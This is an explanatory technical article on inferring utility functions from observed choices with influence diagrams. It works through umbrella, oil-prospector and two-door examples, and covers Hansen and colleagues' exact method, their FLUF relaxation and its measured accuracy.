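# Learning Utility Functions from Behaviour with Influence Diagrams

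## Decisions, utilities and influence diagrams

Learning a utility function from behaviour means working out what someone values from what they choose. An observer sees only the choices and has to find numbers, called utilities, under which those choices would have been the sensible ones to make. Firms that want to know what their customers care about have this problem, and so do programmers who want a computer game to adapt to its player. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a project report from Aalborg University, mentions both applications.

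A choice alone reveals little about what a person values. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, or may think it won't rain. To infer values from a choice, an observer needs a model of what the person could have done, what they knew at the time and what they expected to happen. An influence diagram is one such model, a graph whose nodes stand for the uncertainties, the choices and the things the decision maker values, and whose arrows show what depends on what. The method takes the graph and its probabilities as given and infers the utilities from behaviour.

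*Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, when they replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees, which need a separate branch for every way that events might unfold. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of their paper from the early 1980s, present the diagram as a formal description that computers can process and people with no technical training can read. Analysts used the diagrams to find the best decision from known utilities. Methods for learning utilities from choices came later. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Dirk Ormoneit published one for decision trees in 2001, and in 2004 Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen published one for influence diagrams that also handles inconsistent choices. Around the same time, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning,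 which infers a reward function from behaviour in a Markov decision process, a repeated decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

### Expected utility

Suppose the probability of rain today is 0.3. For a certain person, taking an umbrella has a utility of −1, whether or not it rains. Leaving it behind has a utility of −5 if it rains, because the person gets wet, and 0 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 0 = −1.5. Since −1 is higher than −1.5, the person should take the umbrella.

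The averages in this example are expected utilities. For an option a with possible outcomes o, the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* comes to

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent chooses a, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. Expected utility theory recommends the option for which this sum is largest.

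Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, so that a higher number means only that the person prefers the outcome. But the order of preference is not enough to choose between risky options. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with two gambles. The first gives an even chance of outcomes worth 2 and 4, and the second an even chance of outcomes worth 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble is better. If the 5 is raised to 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second gamble's average rises to 5 and it becomes the better choice. Using expected utility therefore requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are.

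Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure those distances with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5.

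Both sets of numbers describe the same traveller, whose choices could never be evidence for one set over the other. In general, if U represents someone's preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the expected value of aU + b is a · EU + b. This multiplies the gap between any two options by a and keeps their ranking the same. If we double the umbrella utilities and add 10, taking the umbrella scores 8 and leaving it scores 7. The gap grows from 0.5 to 1, but taking the umbrella is still the better option.

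A utility function is thus fixed only up to its scale and zero point, much as temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so anyone learning utilities from behaviour has to set both by convention. In the umbrella example, they are set by giving a dry walk with free hands the value 0 and the burden of the umbrella the value −1. The only informative number is then the 5, which means that getting wet is five times as bad as carrying the umbrella. Hansen and colleagues use a different convention and keep every utility between 0 and 1. Neither convention makes one person's utilities comparable with another's. The encyclopedia gives the example of two travellers who might agree about every lottery, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

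Expected utility theory is primarily an account of how people ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, referring to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, notes that the theory fails to predict how people actually choose in many real situations. This matters more for the inverse problem of inferring utilities from choices than for the ordinary problem of finding the best choice given the utilities. An adviser can recommend the best option to a client who would never have found it alone, but an observer who infers utilities from behaviour must either assume that the person chose well or specify how they chose badly.

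Economists and philosophers also tend to disagree about what the inferred utilities represent. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, a preference is only a disposition to choose, and a utility function summarises the pattern of choices. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take preferences to be judgements that explain the choices. The calculations are the same on both views, but a learned utility function describes something in the person's mind only on the philosophers' view.

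### The parts of an influence diagram

The umbrella problem, with a weather forecast added, can be drawn as an influence diagram. The two chance nodes, Rain and Forecast, stand for uncertain variables. The one decision node, Umbrella, stands for a variable that the agent sets. The two utility nodes, Burden (the nuisance of carrying the umbrella) and Wetness, each stand for a component of what the agent values. Analysts usually draw chance nodes as ovals, decision nodes as rectangles and utility nodes as diamonds. The graph is directed and acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node.

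An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it enters (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010, *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*). An arrow into a chance node represents probabilistic dependence. There is one from Rain to Forecast because a forecast of rain is more likely when rain is coming. An arrow into a decision node represents information the person has when they choose. They have seen the forecast but not the day's weather, so Umbrella has an arrow from Forecast but none from Rain. Arrows into a utility node come from the variables on which that part of the utility depends. Burden has an arrow from Umbrella alone, and Wetness has arrows from Umbrella and Rain. Forecast has no arrow to either because the person doesn't care about the forecast for its own sake.

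If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. Every chance node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for each combination of its parents' values. Every utility node has a table giving one number for each combination of its parents' values. A decision node has no table, because the choice to make there is what has to be worked out.

A diagram with several decisions must also specify their order. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, use a well-known example about an oil prospector who first decides whether to pay for a seismic test (Test) and then whether to drill (Drill). The hole may be dry, wet or soaking (Oil). The test result (Seismic) indicates a lot of oil, some oil or almost none, and takes the value "no test" if the prospector skips the test. Seismic has arrows from Oil and Test, and Drill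 has an arrow from Seismic. The test costs 10, and drilling yields −70, 50 or 200 for a dry, wet or soaking hole respectively.

A path of arrows has to run through all the decision nodes, so that their order is clear. Most work on influence diagrams also makes the no-forgetting assumption: when the agent reaches a later decision, they remember all their earlier decisions and everything they knew when they made them. The prospector at the drilling site still knows whether there was a test. This assumption seems harmless for a person making decisions over one afternoon, but it is a strong one for an organisation whose staff change between decisions. An observer who assumes it wrongly will credit the agent with information that the agent no longer had.

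The utility function gives the total value of an outcome, usually by adding up the utility nodes. Nielsen and Jensen (2013), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (which dates from 1999), also allow a product but then settle on the sum. For the prospector the total is U₁(Test) + U₂(Oil, Drill). Adding requires fewer numbers, because the two tables have eight entries between them, while a single table over all three variables would have twelve. But it also assumes that the test fee lowers the prospector's utility by the same amount after a dry hole as after a soaking one, which might not be true for someone close to bankruptcy.

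So far, the arrows need not stand for causes. An analyst could reverse the arrow between Rain and Forecast, recompute the two probability tables and get the same joint probabilities and the same best choice. A causal influence diagram doesn't allow this reversal, because its arrows into chance and utility nodes must stand for causal effects. Causal direction depends on what outside interference would change. Tampering with the forecast does not change the weather, so the arrow can only run from Rain to Forecast. This definition comes from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), a study of what AI systems have reason to observe and to influence. According to the paper, older work often required causal arrows only downstream of the decisions. That is enough for choosing well, since the agent needs to know what each decision would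 bring about.

### Solving a diagram

A solution is a policy, a rule that gives a choice for everything the agent might know when it decides. (Some authors call this a strategy and use "policy" for the part that belongs to a single decision.) The umbrella problem has three possible forecasts and two choices for each, so it has eight policies, few enough to compare one by one. This soon becomes impractical as problems grow. *Sequential Decisions*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook at artint.info, has an example in which someone hears a report that people are leaving a building, decides whether to check for smoke and then decides whether to call the fire department. Every variable has just two values, but there are 4 rules for checking and 256 for calling, which makes 1,024 policies.

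The method that avoids the enumeration has two ingredients. One is the chain rule for influence diagrams, by which the joint probability of all the chance nodes, given the decisions, is the product of their separate tables:

P(chance nodes | decisions) = Π P(X | parents of X).

For the prospector this is P(Oil) · P(Seismic | Oil, Test). Nobody has to state a probability for every combination of events.

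The other ingredient is working backwards from the last decision. For each thing the agent might know at that point, we average each choice's utility over whatever is still unknown and pick the choice with the highest average. We then treat that decision as settled, replace it with its value, and move to the decision before it.

The umbrella problem with a forecast shows a single round of this. The probabilities come from artint.info. On days without rain, the forecast is sunny, cloudy or rainy with probability 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and on days with rain, with probability 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. Rain and a cloudy forecast occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and a dry day and a cloudy forecast with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance of rain after a cloudy forecast is therefore 0.075 / 0.215, or about 0.35. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected loss of 5 × 0.075 / 0.215, or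 about 1.74, and taking it has a loss of 1. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for the other forecasts, with losses of 1 and 5 throughout.

| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Probability of rain, given it | Take | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.535 | 0.08 | −1 | −0.42 | Leave |
| Cloudy | 0.215 | 0.35 | −1 | −1.74 | Take |
| Rainy | 0.250 | 0.72 | −1 | −3.60 | Take |

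Averaging the best values over the forecasts gives 0.535 × (−0.42) + 0.215 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−1) ≈ −0.69. Without a forecast, the best value was −1, so seeing the forecast is worth about 0.31 to this person, nearly a third of the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. All of the gain comes from the sunny forecasts, when they leave the umbrella at home.

The prospector needs two rounds. Written out, the maximum expected utility is

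MEU = max_Test Σ_Seismic max_Drill Σ_Oil P(Oil) · P(Seismic | Oil, Test) · (U₁(Test) + U₂(Oil, Drill)),

and the way to read it is from the inside out. Average over the oil, which nobody has seen. For each test result, choose whether to drill. Average over the test results, and finally choose whether to test. The best policy turns out to be to test, and to drill unless the result points to almost no oil. Its expected utility is 22.5, against 20 for drilling without a test. For any number of decisions the pattern is the same. Let I₀ be the chance nodes that the agent observes before the first decision, I₁ those observed between the first decision and the second, and so on up to Iₙ, which the agent sees after the last decision or never. Then

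MEU = Σ_I₀ max_D₁ Σ_I₁ … max_Dₙ Σ_Iₙ P(chance nodes | decisions) · U.

The order of the sums and maxima affects the result. If someone solving the umbrella problem without a forecast took the maximum first and then averaged over the weather, they would get −0.3, the expected utility of carrying an umbrella on exactly those days when it rains. This answer is right only for a person who knows the weather in advance. The error is serious when the aim is to learn utilities, because the observer would be judging the agent's choices as if the agent had knowledge it never had.

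Multiplying out the whole expression soon becomes impractical because the joint probability table grows exponentially with the number of variables. Working algorithms eliminate the variables one at a time to keep the tables small. According to Bielza and colleagues, Ross Shachter published the first of these algorithms.

### Which part of the past matters

Under no-forgetting, what the agent knows can only grow. By the tenth decision it may include dozens of variables, most of them irrelevant to the choice. For example, the prospector has already paid the fee of 10 for the test when deciding whether to drill. The fee lowers the value of drilling and of walking away by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the seismic result.

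The fee does affect the prospector's expected utility, and Nielsen and Jensen show that it is easy to miss the difference between affecting expected utility and affecting the choice. An earlier algorithm by Shachter, meant to find the information a decision requires, could keep a variable that has no influence on the best choice. Eliminating the decisions one by one and seeing which variables remain attached has the same defect, because such a variable can still affect the expected utility at a decision. Nielsen and Jensen instead first find the utility nodes on which the choice depends, and then identify the observations relevant to those nodes.

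An observation can also be useless because another one makes it redundant. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends how many calories someone should eat. It can't measure the person's physical activity, but it has a step count and an estimate of walking distance based only on that count. The step count is useful, but the distance estimate adds nothing to it. For a single decision, they prove a criterion that needs only the graph. An observation can matter if, given the decision and all the other observations, it may still carry information about a utility node that the decision can influence. Otherwise, the analyst may delete its arrow into the decision.

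The values of the remaining variables make up the decision context, which is what the agent knows and has reason to take into account when choosing. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 different pasts, and an observer would need years to see a person choose in all of them. If only two of the variables matter, there are four contexts, and the observer can treat choices made in otherwise very different circumstances as evidence about the same context.

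Hansen and colleagues call a variable relevant if changing its value, with the rest of the past held constant, can change what the agent does. This depends on the agent's utilities, which the observer does not know. With the probabilities above, someone who loses 20 units of utility by getting wet takes the umbrella whatever the forecast, so the forecast is irrelevant for them by this definition. An observer who does not yet know this utility has to rely on the graph and keep every variable that could matter under some set of tables. The contexts will then sometimes be finer than necessary, which wastes data but is safer than merging two situations that the person treats differently.

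### The umbrella problem in reverse

In the umbrella problem without a forecast, rain has probability 0.3 and carrying the umbrella has utility −1. Suppose now that getting wet has utility −w, where w is unknown. Taking the umbrella has expected utility −1, and leaving it has expected utility −0.3w. In the forward problem, w was 5 and we used it to find the best choice. Here the observer sees the person take the umbrella and wants to know which values of w could have led to that choice.

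Behaviour carries information about these utilities. The textbook version of the problem, at artint.info, uses the same probabilities of rain and of each forecast but different utilities: 100 for a dry day without the umbrella, 70 for a rainy day with it, 20 for carrying it on a dry day and 0 for getting wet. An agent with those utilities leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast is cloudy, whereas the agent with costs of 1 and 5 takes it. The two agents behave identically when the forecast is sunny or rainy, so no number of observations on those days would tell them apart.

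Hansen and colleagues' methods assume that the influence diagram is complete except for its utilities, that the observer knows the agent's probabilities, and that the agent tries to maximise expected utility. The agent must also not be using a similar learning method on the observer, since each would then be predicting the other's predictions without end. Knowing the agent's probabilities is perhaps the hardest of these conditions to meet in practice. Without them, an observer who sees someone take an umbrella cannot tell whether that person puts the chance of rain at 0.1 and the disutility of getting wet at 20, or puts them at 0.6 and 2.

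If the conditions do hold, an observer who sees the person carrying the umbrella can infer that leaving it was no better than taking it. This gives the observer the inequality −1 ≥ −0.3w rather than the value 5.

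## What an observed choice implies about utilities

The inequality −1 ≥ −0.3w holds when w is at least 10/3. If an observer sees someone leave home with an umbrella on a day without a forecast, the observer can rule out every value of w below 10/3 but none above it. Watching the same person on more such days adds nothing, because the same choice under the same odds gives the same inequality. To learn more, the observer has to see the person choose under different odds.

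A forecast changes the chance of rain, and so changes what a choice implies about w. The chance of rain after a cloudy forecast is about 0.349, so someone who takes the umbrella must have a w of at least 1/0.349, or 2.87. Someone who leaves it at home after a sunny forecast must have a w of at most 11.89. The threshold for a rainy forecast is 1/0.72, or 1.39. These three thresholds divide the possible values of w into four intervals, each corresponding to one policy.

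| Forecasts after which the person takes the umbrella | Values of w that explain this |
|---|---|
| None | Below 1.39 |
| Rainy | 1.39 to 2.87 |
| Cloudy and rainy | 2.87 to 11.89 |
| Sunny, cloudy and rainy | Above 11.89 |

The person in the umbrella problem, whose w is 5, belongs in the third row. Once the observer has seen this person choose after each of the three forecasts, watching for more days cannot narrow the interval further.

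No value of w is consistent with the other four of the eight policies. A person who takes the umbrella only after sunny forecasts can't be trying to stay dry, but may want shade. To represent that, the observer would need another unknown, the value of having an umbrella on a dry day, which the example sets to zero.

### The general form

The same reasoning works for any influence diagram. Number the entries of all the utility tables and call them v₁, v₂, and so on up to vₘ. Suppose that the person is in a particular decision context and chooses option d, and that the observer knows what the person would do afterwards. The diagram then determines a probability cᵢ(d) that entry i is the one that applies. The expected utility of d is the sum of these probabilities times the entries:

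EU(d) = Σᵢ cᵢ(d) · vᵢ.

If the observer sees the person choose d\*, then for every other available option d,

Σᵢ [cᵢ(d\*) − cᵢ(d)] · vᵢ > 0.

The observer can calculate everything in the square brackets. The unknown utilities are only multiplied by these constants, so the inequality is linear. If the probabilities were also unknown, the inequality would contain products of unknowns and be much harder to handle. A decision with four options gives three such inequalities for each context in which the observer sees the person choose.

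With three unknown utilities, every possible utility function is a point in three-dimensional space. Each inequality limits the possible points to one side of a plane. The points that satisfy every inequality make up the feasible region, the set of utility functions under which every observed choice was optimal.

Different kinds of work can start from this region. Lei (2020), in *Learning Influence Diagram Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, also treats past decisions as constraints on the utilities of a diagram with known structure and probabilities, and combines them with a prior probability distribution over utility functions. Benabbou and Perny, in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, ask which policies could still be optimal when linear constraints from observed preferences leave the utilities imprecise. An adviser may not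 need exact utilities if one policy is best throughout the region.

### Constant utility functions and ties

The umbrella inequality allowed ties (≥), but the general one does not (>). Someone who values all outcomes equally has no reason to prefer any option, so if ties were allowed, a constant utility function would be compatible with every possible choice and no amount of evidence could rule it out.

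The algebra shows the same thing. Exactly one entry of each utility table applies in the end, so the probabilities cᵢ(d\*) for each table sum to 1, as do the probabilities cᵢ(d), and their differences sum to 0. If all the entries of a table are equal, it contributes that common value times 0 to the inequality. When every table is constant, the left-hand side is therefore 0, which satisfies "≥ 0" but not "> 0". Hansen and colleagues prove this for every constraint that comes from a fully observed policy, and use strict inequalities to exclude what they call the trivial utility function.

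All the planes therefore pass through the constant functions. The feasible region is a wedge with its edge along these functions, and no number of observations can separate it from them. If we shrink all the differences between outcomes in any feasible utility function by a factor of 1,000, the result is almost constant but still satisfies every inequality, because each left-hand side is just 1,000 times smaller. Since the scale of utility is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that the person might be nearly indifferent.

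A drawback of strict inequalities is that they also exclude genuine ties. Someone whose w is exactly 2.87 is indifferent after a cloudy forecast, and might take the umbrella on Monday and leave it on Tuesday. The strict inequalities then require w to be both above and below 2.87, so the region is empty. If ties were allowed, the observer would correctly infer that w = 2.87.

Allowing ties can still leave only a constant utility function. Let b be the disutility of carrying the umbrella, which has been 1 so far. If the person also wavers after rainy forecasts, the two ties require b = 0.349w and b = 0.72w, so the only solution is b = w = 0, which makes utility constant. According to LessWrong's wiki page *utility extraction*, methods that assume consistent behaviour can extract only trivial utility functions from inconsistent choices. With strict inequalities, the observer gets an empty region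 instead and so knows that some assumption has failed. A later section covers how to repair the region.

### From the last decision to the first

When a person makes several decisions, the value of an early choice depends on what they will do later. The observer therefore begins with the last decision. No other decision follows it, so the observer can write its inequalities using only the diagram's probabilities.

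The observer then replaces that decision node with a chance node that, in each decision context, gives probability 1 to the option the person chose and 0 to all the others. The decision before it is now the last one, and the observer treats it the same way, continuing until no decisions are left. Solving a diagram also works backwards from the last decision, but it takes a maximum at each one. Using the observed choice instead of the maximum keeps the expected utilities linear in the unknowns.

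Hansen and colleagues work through an abstract example with two decisions, which we can present as a game. A player opens door A or door B, and a light then turns red or green. The probability of red is 0.3 if the player opens door A and 0.75 if the player opens door B. After seeing the light, the player presses button C or button D and receives one of three prizes, with probabilities that depend on the light and the button. The observer wants to learn the utilities of the three prizes, v₁, v₂ and v₃.

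| Light | Button | Prize 1 | Prize 2 | Prize 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Red | D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Green | C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Green | D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The observer watches one game. The player opens door B, sees a red light and presses D.

The button comes last, so the observer starts there. On a red light, D was better than C:

0.1v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.5v₃ > 0.4v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.4v₃,

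which simplifies to

−0.3v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃ > 0.

The coefficients sum to 0 because pressing D only moves probability between prizes, taking 0.3 from prize 1 and giving 0.2 to prize 2 and 0.1 to prize 3. The player's choice shows that prize 1 is worth less to them than a mixture of prizes 2 and 3 in those proportions, but it doesn't determine how they rank the three prizes. For example, they might like prize 2 best and prize 3 least, with utilities of 0.5, 1 and 0 for prizes 1, 2 and 3. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the inequality rules out exactly half of the possible utility functions.

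To interpret the choice of door, the observer also needs to know what the player does on a green light. Suppose for a moment that in another game the player pressed D on green. The observer can then replace the button decision with a chance node that always gives D. Door B leads to the three prizes with probabilities

0.75 × (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) + 0.25 × (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) = (0.15, 0.325, 0.525),

and door A leads to them with probabilities

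0.3 × (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) = (0.24, 0.19, 0.57).

Since the player opened door B,

−0.09v₁ + 0.135v₂ − 0.045v₃ > 0,

or, more simply, 3v₂ > 2v₁ + v₃. Pressing D on green gives a further inequality, 3v₂ < v₁ + 2v₃. The two can hold together only if v₁ is less than v₃, so we can set v₁ = 0 and v₃ = 1 to fix the scale. The utility of prize 2 then lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

### Contexts in which nobody has seen the person choose

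The light was red in the game the observer watched. The value of each door depends on which button the player would have pressed on green, which the observer does not know.

When decisions follow one another, an observer normally sees only part of the decision maker's strategy. Suppose the oil prospector pays for a seismic test, gets a result that points to a lot of oil, and drills. The test was worth its fee because a bad result would have stopped the prospector from drilling, but the observer has not seen the prospector respond to a bad result.

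Some tests will go badly, so an observer who waits will eventually see what the prospector does after a bad result. But if the prospector always tests, the observer will never see whether the prospector would drill without a test. The observer needs to know this because skipping the test is the alternative that the prospector rejected.

If the person acts optimally, they would choose the best option in the unobserved context too. The value of a green light is therefore the larger of

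0.1v₁ + 0.7v₂ + 0.2v₃ (pressing C) and 0.3v₁ + 0.1v₂ + 0.6v₃ (pressing D).

This maximum is not linear in the utilities, because which button is better depends on the utilities the observer is trying to learn. Hansen and colleagues' exact method, which they call the optimal method, splits the space of utilities into parts. In each part, one button is best on green, so the observer can proceed as if the player had pressed it.

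In the part where D is best on green, the calculation is the one above, and v₂ lies between 1/3 and 2/3 (still with v₁ = 0 and v₃ = 1). In the part where C is best, door B leads to the prizes with probabilities (0.1, 0.475, 0.425) and door A with probabilities (0.1, 0.61, 0.29). Opening door B then requires

−0.135v₂ + 0.135v₃ > 0,

which means that v₃ is greater than v₂. Pressing C on green is best when 3v₂ is at least v₁ + 2v₃, so v₂ lies between 2/3 and 1 in this part. Where the two parts meet, at v₂ = 2/3, the player is indifferent between the buttons on green but still prefers door B. Joining the parts gives every v₂ between 1/3 and 1.

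A shortcut confirms this result. Door B differs from door A only in that its probability of a red light is 0.45 higher, so a player who opens B must prefer a red light to a green one. The player presses D after a red light, which gives red a value of 0.1v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.5v₃. This must exceed the value of green with either button. Comparing it with pressing C after green gives v₃ > v₂, and comparing it with pressing D gives 3v₂ > 2v₁ + v₃. Together these imply v₂ > v₁, so prize 3 is the best and prize 1 the worst.

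The limits on v₂ also make intuitive sense. If prize 2 were worth only 0.2, the player would want a green light to press D for a 0.6 chance of prize 3. If prize 2 were worth more than prize 3, the player would also want a green light, but to press C for a 0.7 chance of prize 2.

From one game, the observer has learned the order of the player's utilities for three prizes and limits on how far apart those utilities are. Among all utility functions with values between 0 and 1, only one in nine satisfies the exact conditions, compared with one in two for the button choice alone. Most of the information comes from the door choice, although the observer could not interpret it without first knowing what the player does on red.

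### Regions that come in pieces

The exact region in this example has flat sides and no gaps, but not every region does. Suppose another player opens door A, sees red and presses D. This player must prefer a green light to a red one, so at least one of the buttons on green must have a higher value than red. The region therefore includes utilities that meet this condition for either button, rather than only those that meet it for both.

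Utilities of 0, 1 and 0 explain this player's choices, because pressing C on green then gives 0.7 and a red light gives 0.4. Utilities of 0, 0 and 1 also explain them, because pressing D on green then gives 0.6 and a red light gives 0.5. A blend of the two, with utilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, does not explain them, because either button on green is then worth 0.40 and a red light is worth 0.46, so the player would have opened door B. The feasible region consists of two separate pieces, one where prize 2 is worth at least as much as prize 3 and one where it is worth much less.

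In general, the shape of the region of utility functions that fit the choice depends on which side of the inequality the maximum is on. If the unobserved context is more likely after the rejected option, the chosen option must be better than every continuation, and the region has flat sides and stays in one piece. If the context is more likely after the chosen option, one good continuation is enough to justify the choice, and the region can split into separate pieces. The average of two utility functions that fit the choice may then not fit it, and standard linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) no longer applies directly.

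More data reduce this problem. If the person's utilities don't change, the observer will eventually see every context that the person's choices can lead to. The remaining unobserved contexts follow only rejected options, so their maxima are all on the harmless side.

### FLUF's looser constraints

A year before their 2005 report, Hansen and colleagues developed FLUF ("FLUF Learning Utility Function"), a method that avoids splitting the space. It keeps every constraint linear by weakening some of them, using upper and lower bounds that Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit had introduced for decision trees.

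When a context is unobserved, FLUF treats each entry of the utility table separately rather than finding the option that would be best overall. For the option the person chose earlier, it gives each entry the highest probability that any later choice could produce, which yields an upper bound on the expected utility. For each rejected option, it uses the lowest such probability, which yields a lower bound. FLUF requires only that the upper bound for the chosen option exceed the lower bound for each rejected one. The true expected utilities lie within these bounds, so FLUF never excludes the person's real utility function, provided that the other assumptions hold.

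In the game, the highest probabilities on a green light are 0.3 for prize 1 (by pressing D), 0.7 for prize 2 (by pressing C) and 0.6 for prize 3 (by pressing D). The upper bound for door B has the coefficients

0.75 × (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) + 0.25 × (0.3, 0.7, 0.6) = (0.15, 0.475, 0.525).

The lowest probabilities on green are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the lower bound for door A has the coefficients

0.3 × (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) = (0.10, 0.19, 0.29).

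Subtracting one from the other gives FLUF's constraint for the door:

0.05v₁ + 0.285v₂ + 0.235v₃ > 0.

With utilities between 0 and 1, this holds for every utility function except one that is 0 everywhere. So the choice of door, which was the most informative part of the exact treatment, now contributes nothing. FLUF has only the constraint from the button, which leaves half of the possible utility functions, compared with a ninth under the exact treatment.

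The calculation printed in the 2005 report contains two errors. For a red light behind door A, it uses the probabilities for button C, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), although the player pressed D. It also leaves out the factor of 0.7 for a green light. Correcting both errors gives the constraint −0.07v₁ + 0.315v₂ + 0.205v₃ > 0. This constraint excludes some utility functions, but all of them already violate the constraint from the button, so the correction does not change FLUF's feasible region.

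FLUF loses some information because it does not fix which button the player presses, and Hansen and colleagues identify this as the source of the inaccuracy. The three highest probabilities on green add up to 1.6 and the three lowest to 0.4, and no real choice could produce either set. Less obviously, FLUF also loses information by treating green behind door A and green behind door B separately. The player faces the same decision in both cases and would press the same button, but FLUF in effect assumes that the player does impossibly well on green behind door B and impossibly badly behind door A.

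As a result, FLUF's region contains utility functions that do not explain the data. Hansen and colleagues give the example of utilities 0, 1 and 0, which satisfy FLUF's constraints. Under these utilities, door A is worth 0.61 and door B 0.475, so the player would have opened door A instead of door B.

The relaxed constraints also depend on the zero point of the utilities, which should be arbitrary. Utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 describe the same preferences as utilities of −1, −0.5 and 0. Both sets give the same result in the exact inequalities, whose coefficients sum to 0. The coefficients of FLUF's constraint for the door sum to 0.57, and only the first set satisfies it. A higher probability lowers the contribution of a negative entry, so FLUF's bounds are valid only under a convention such as keeping all utilities between 0 and 1.

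### How well FLUF reproduces what it has seen

Hansen and colleagues used a larger diagram to measure the effect of the relaxation. It has seven chance nodes, two decisions and two utility nodes with 25 unknown entries in total. The simulated agent makes two observations with four possible results each, chooses among four options, makes another observation with seven possible results, and then chooses among three options. Its utilities never change and it always chooses optimally, so at least one utility function explains all its behaviour.

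FLUF received 200 cases, one at a time. After each case, it picked a single utility function from its region (the next section describes how). The score was the share of cases seen so far for which this function reproduced both decisions. Averaged over 30 runs, the score was about 80% after the first case and stabilised at that level after about 20 cases. The exact method would score 100% by definition, since every utility function in its region explains every observed choice. The 20% shortfall therefore directly measures the accuracy lost to the relaxation in this diagram. Reproducing cases already seen is also an easier test than predicting new ones.

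The errors should mostly concern the earlier decision, because FLUF relaxes nothing at the last one. In a separate experiment with ten runs on the same diagram, FLUF came to predict the last decision correctly about 98% of the time, weighted by how often each context occurs, but the earlier one only about 80% of the time. When Hansen and colleagues added a third decision before these two, FLUF's accuracy on it moved between 40% and 80% while the agent's utilities stayed fixed, and showed no sign of improving. Random guessing among that decision's three options would be right a third of the time. A different method, which fills in the missing choices with guesses, reached 95% on the same decision, so the decision could be predicted.

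A plausible explanation for the failure to improve is the structure of the diagram. With two decisions, the context of the second consists of the three observations and the earlier choice, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 448 combinations. An agent that always makes the same earlier choice after the same observations can reach at most 4 × 4 × 7 = 112 of them. The rest follow options that the agent rejects, so FLUF must keep using its loose lower bounds for them, however many cases it is given.

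Wrong predictions did not always greatly reduce expected utility. After 22 cases in the two-decision diagram, FLUF's predicted policy achieved 98% of the best possible expected utility under the agent's true utilities. Many of the errors must have involved options nearly as good as the agent's own. This might be acceptable for giving sensible advice, but an error rate of 20% would be more serious for someone who needs to anticipate an opponent's next move.

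### The cost of being exact

Hansen and colleagues never implemented the exact method because they considered it too complex to be practical. As they describe it, the method needs a separate set of inequalities for every policy that the person might follow in the unobserved contexts. The number of these policies is the number of options raised to the power of the number of contexts. In an appendix to their report, they multiply the two numbers instead, which gives far too low a count. In the two-decision diagram, more than 300 possible contexts of the last decision never occur for a consistent agent. With three options in each, there are more than 10¹⁴³ policies. Many of them would not be optimal under any utility function, just as four of the eight umbrella policies fit no value of w, but a program would still have to identify and discard these.

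For contexts that follow only rejected options, the observer can find the exact region with much less computation. The observer introduces one extra unknown for each context, requires it to be at least as large as the expected utility of every option there, and uses it in place of the maximum. All the inequalities are then linear again. In the two-decision diagram, this replaces the enormous list of policies with a few hundred additional unknowns. The method does not work for unobserved contexts that may follow the chosen option, because the region can then come in pieces. Some splitting may therefore be unavoidable when the observer has seen few cases.

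FLUF also becomes slow as diagrams grow. On a laptop with a 1.6 GHz processor, it took just under 30 minutes to process 200 cases in the two-decision diagram. In a diagram with four decisions and 121 utility entries, it had not finished the first case after 30 minutes.

Checking one proposed utility function is much easier than describing the whole region. The observer enters its values in the utility tables, solves the diagram as usual and checks whether each observed choice is the best one. This requires no relaxation and would show when the utility function FLUF picked fails to explain the data.

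## Choosing among the utility functions that fit

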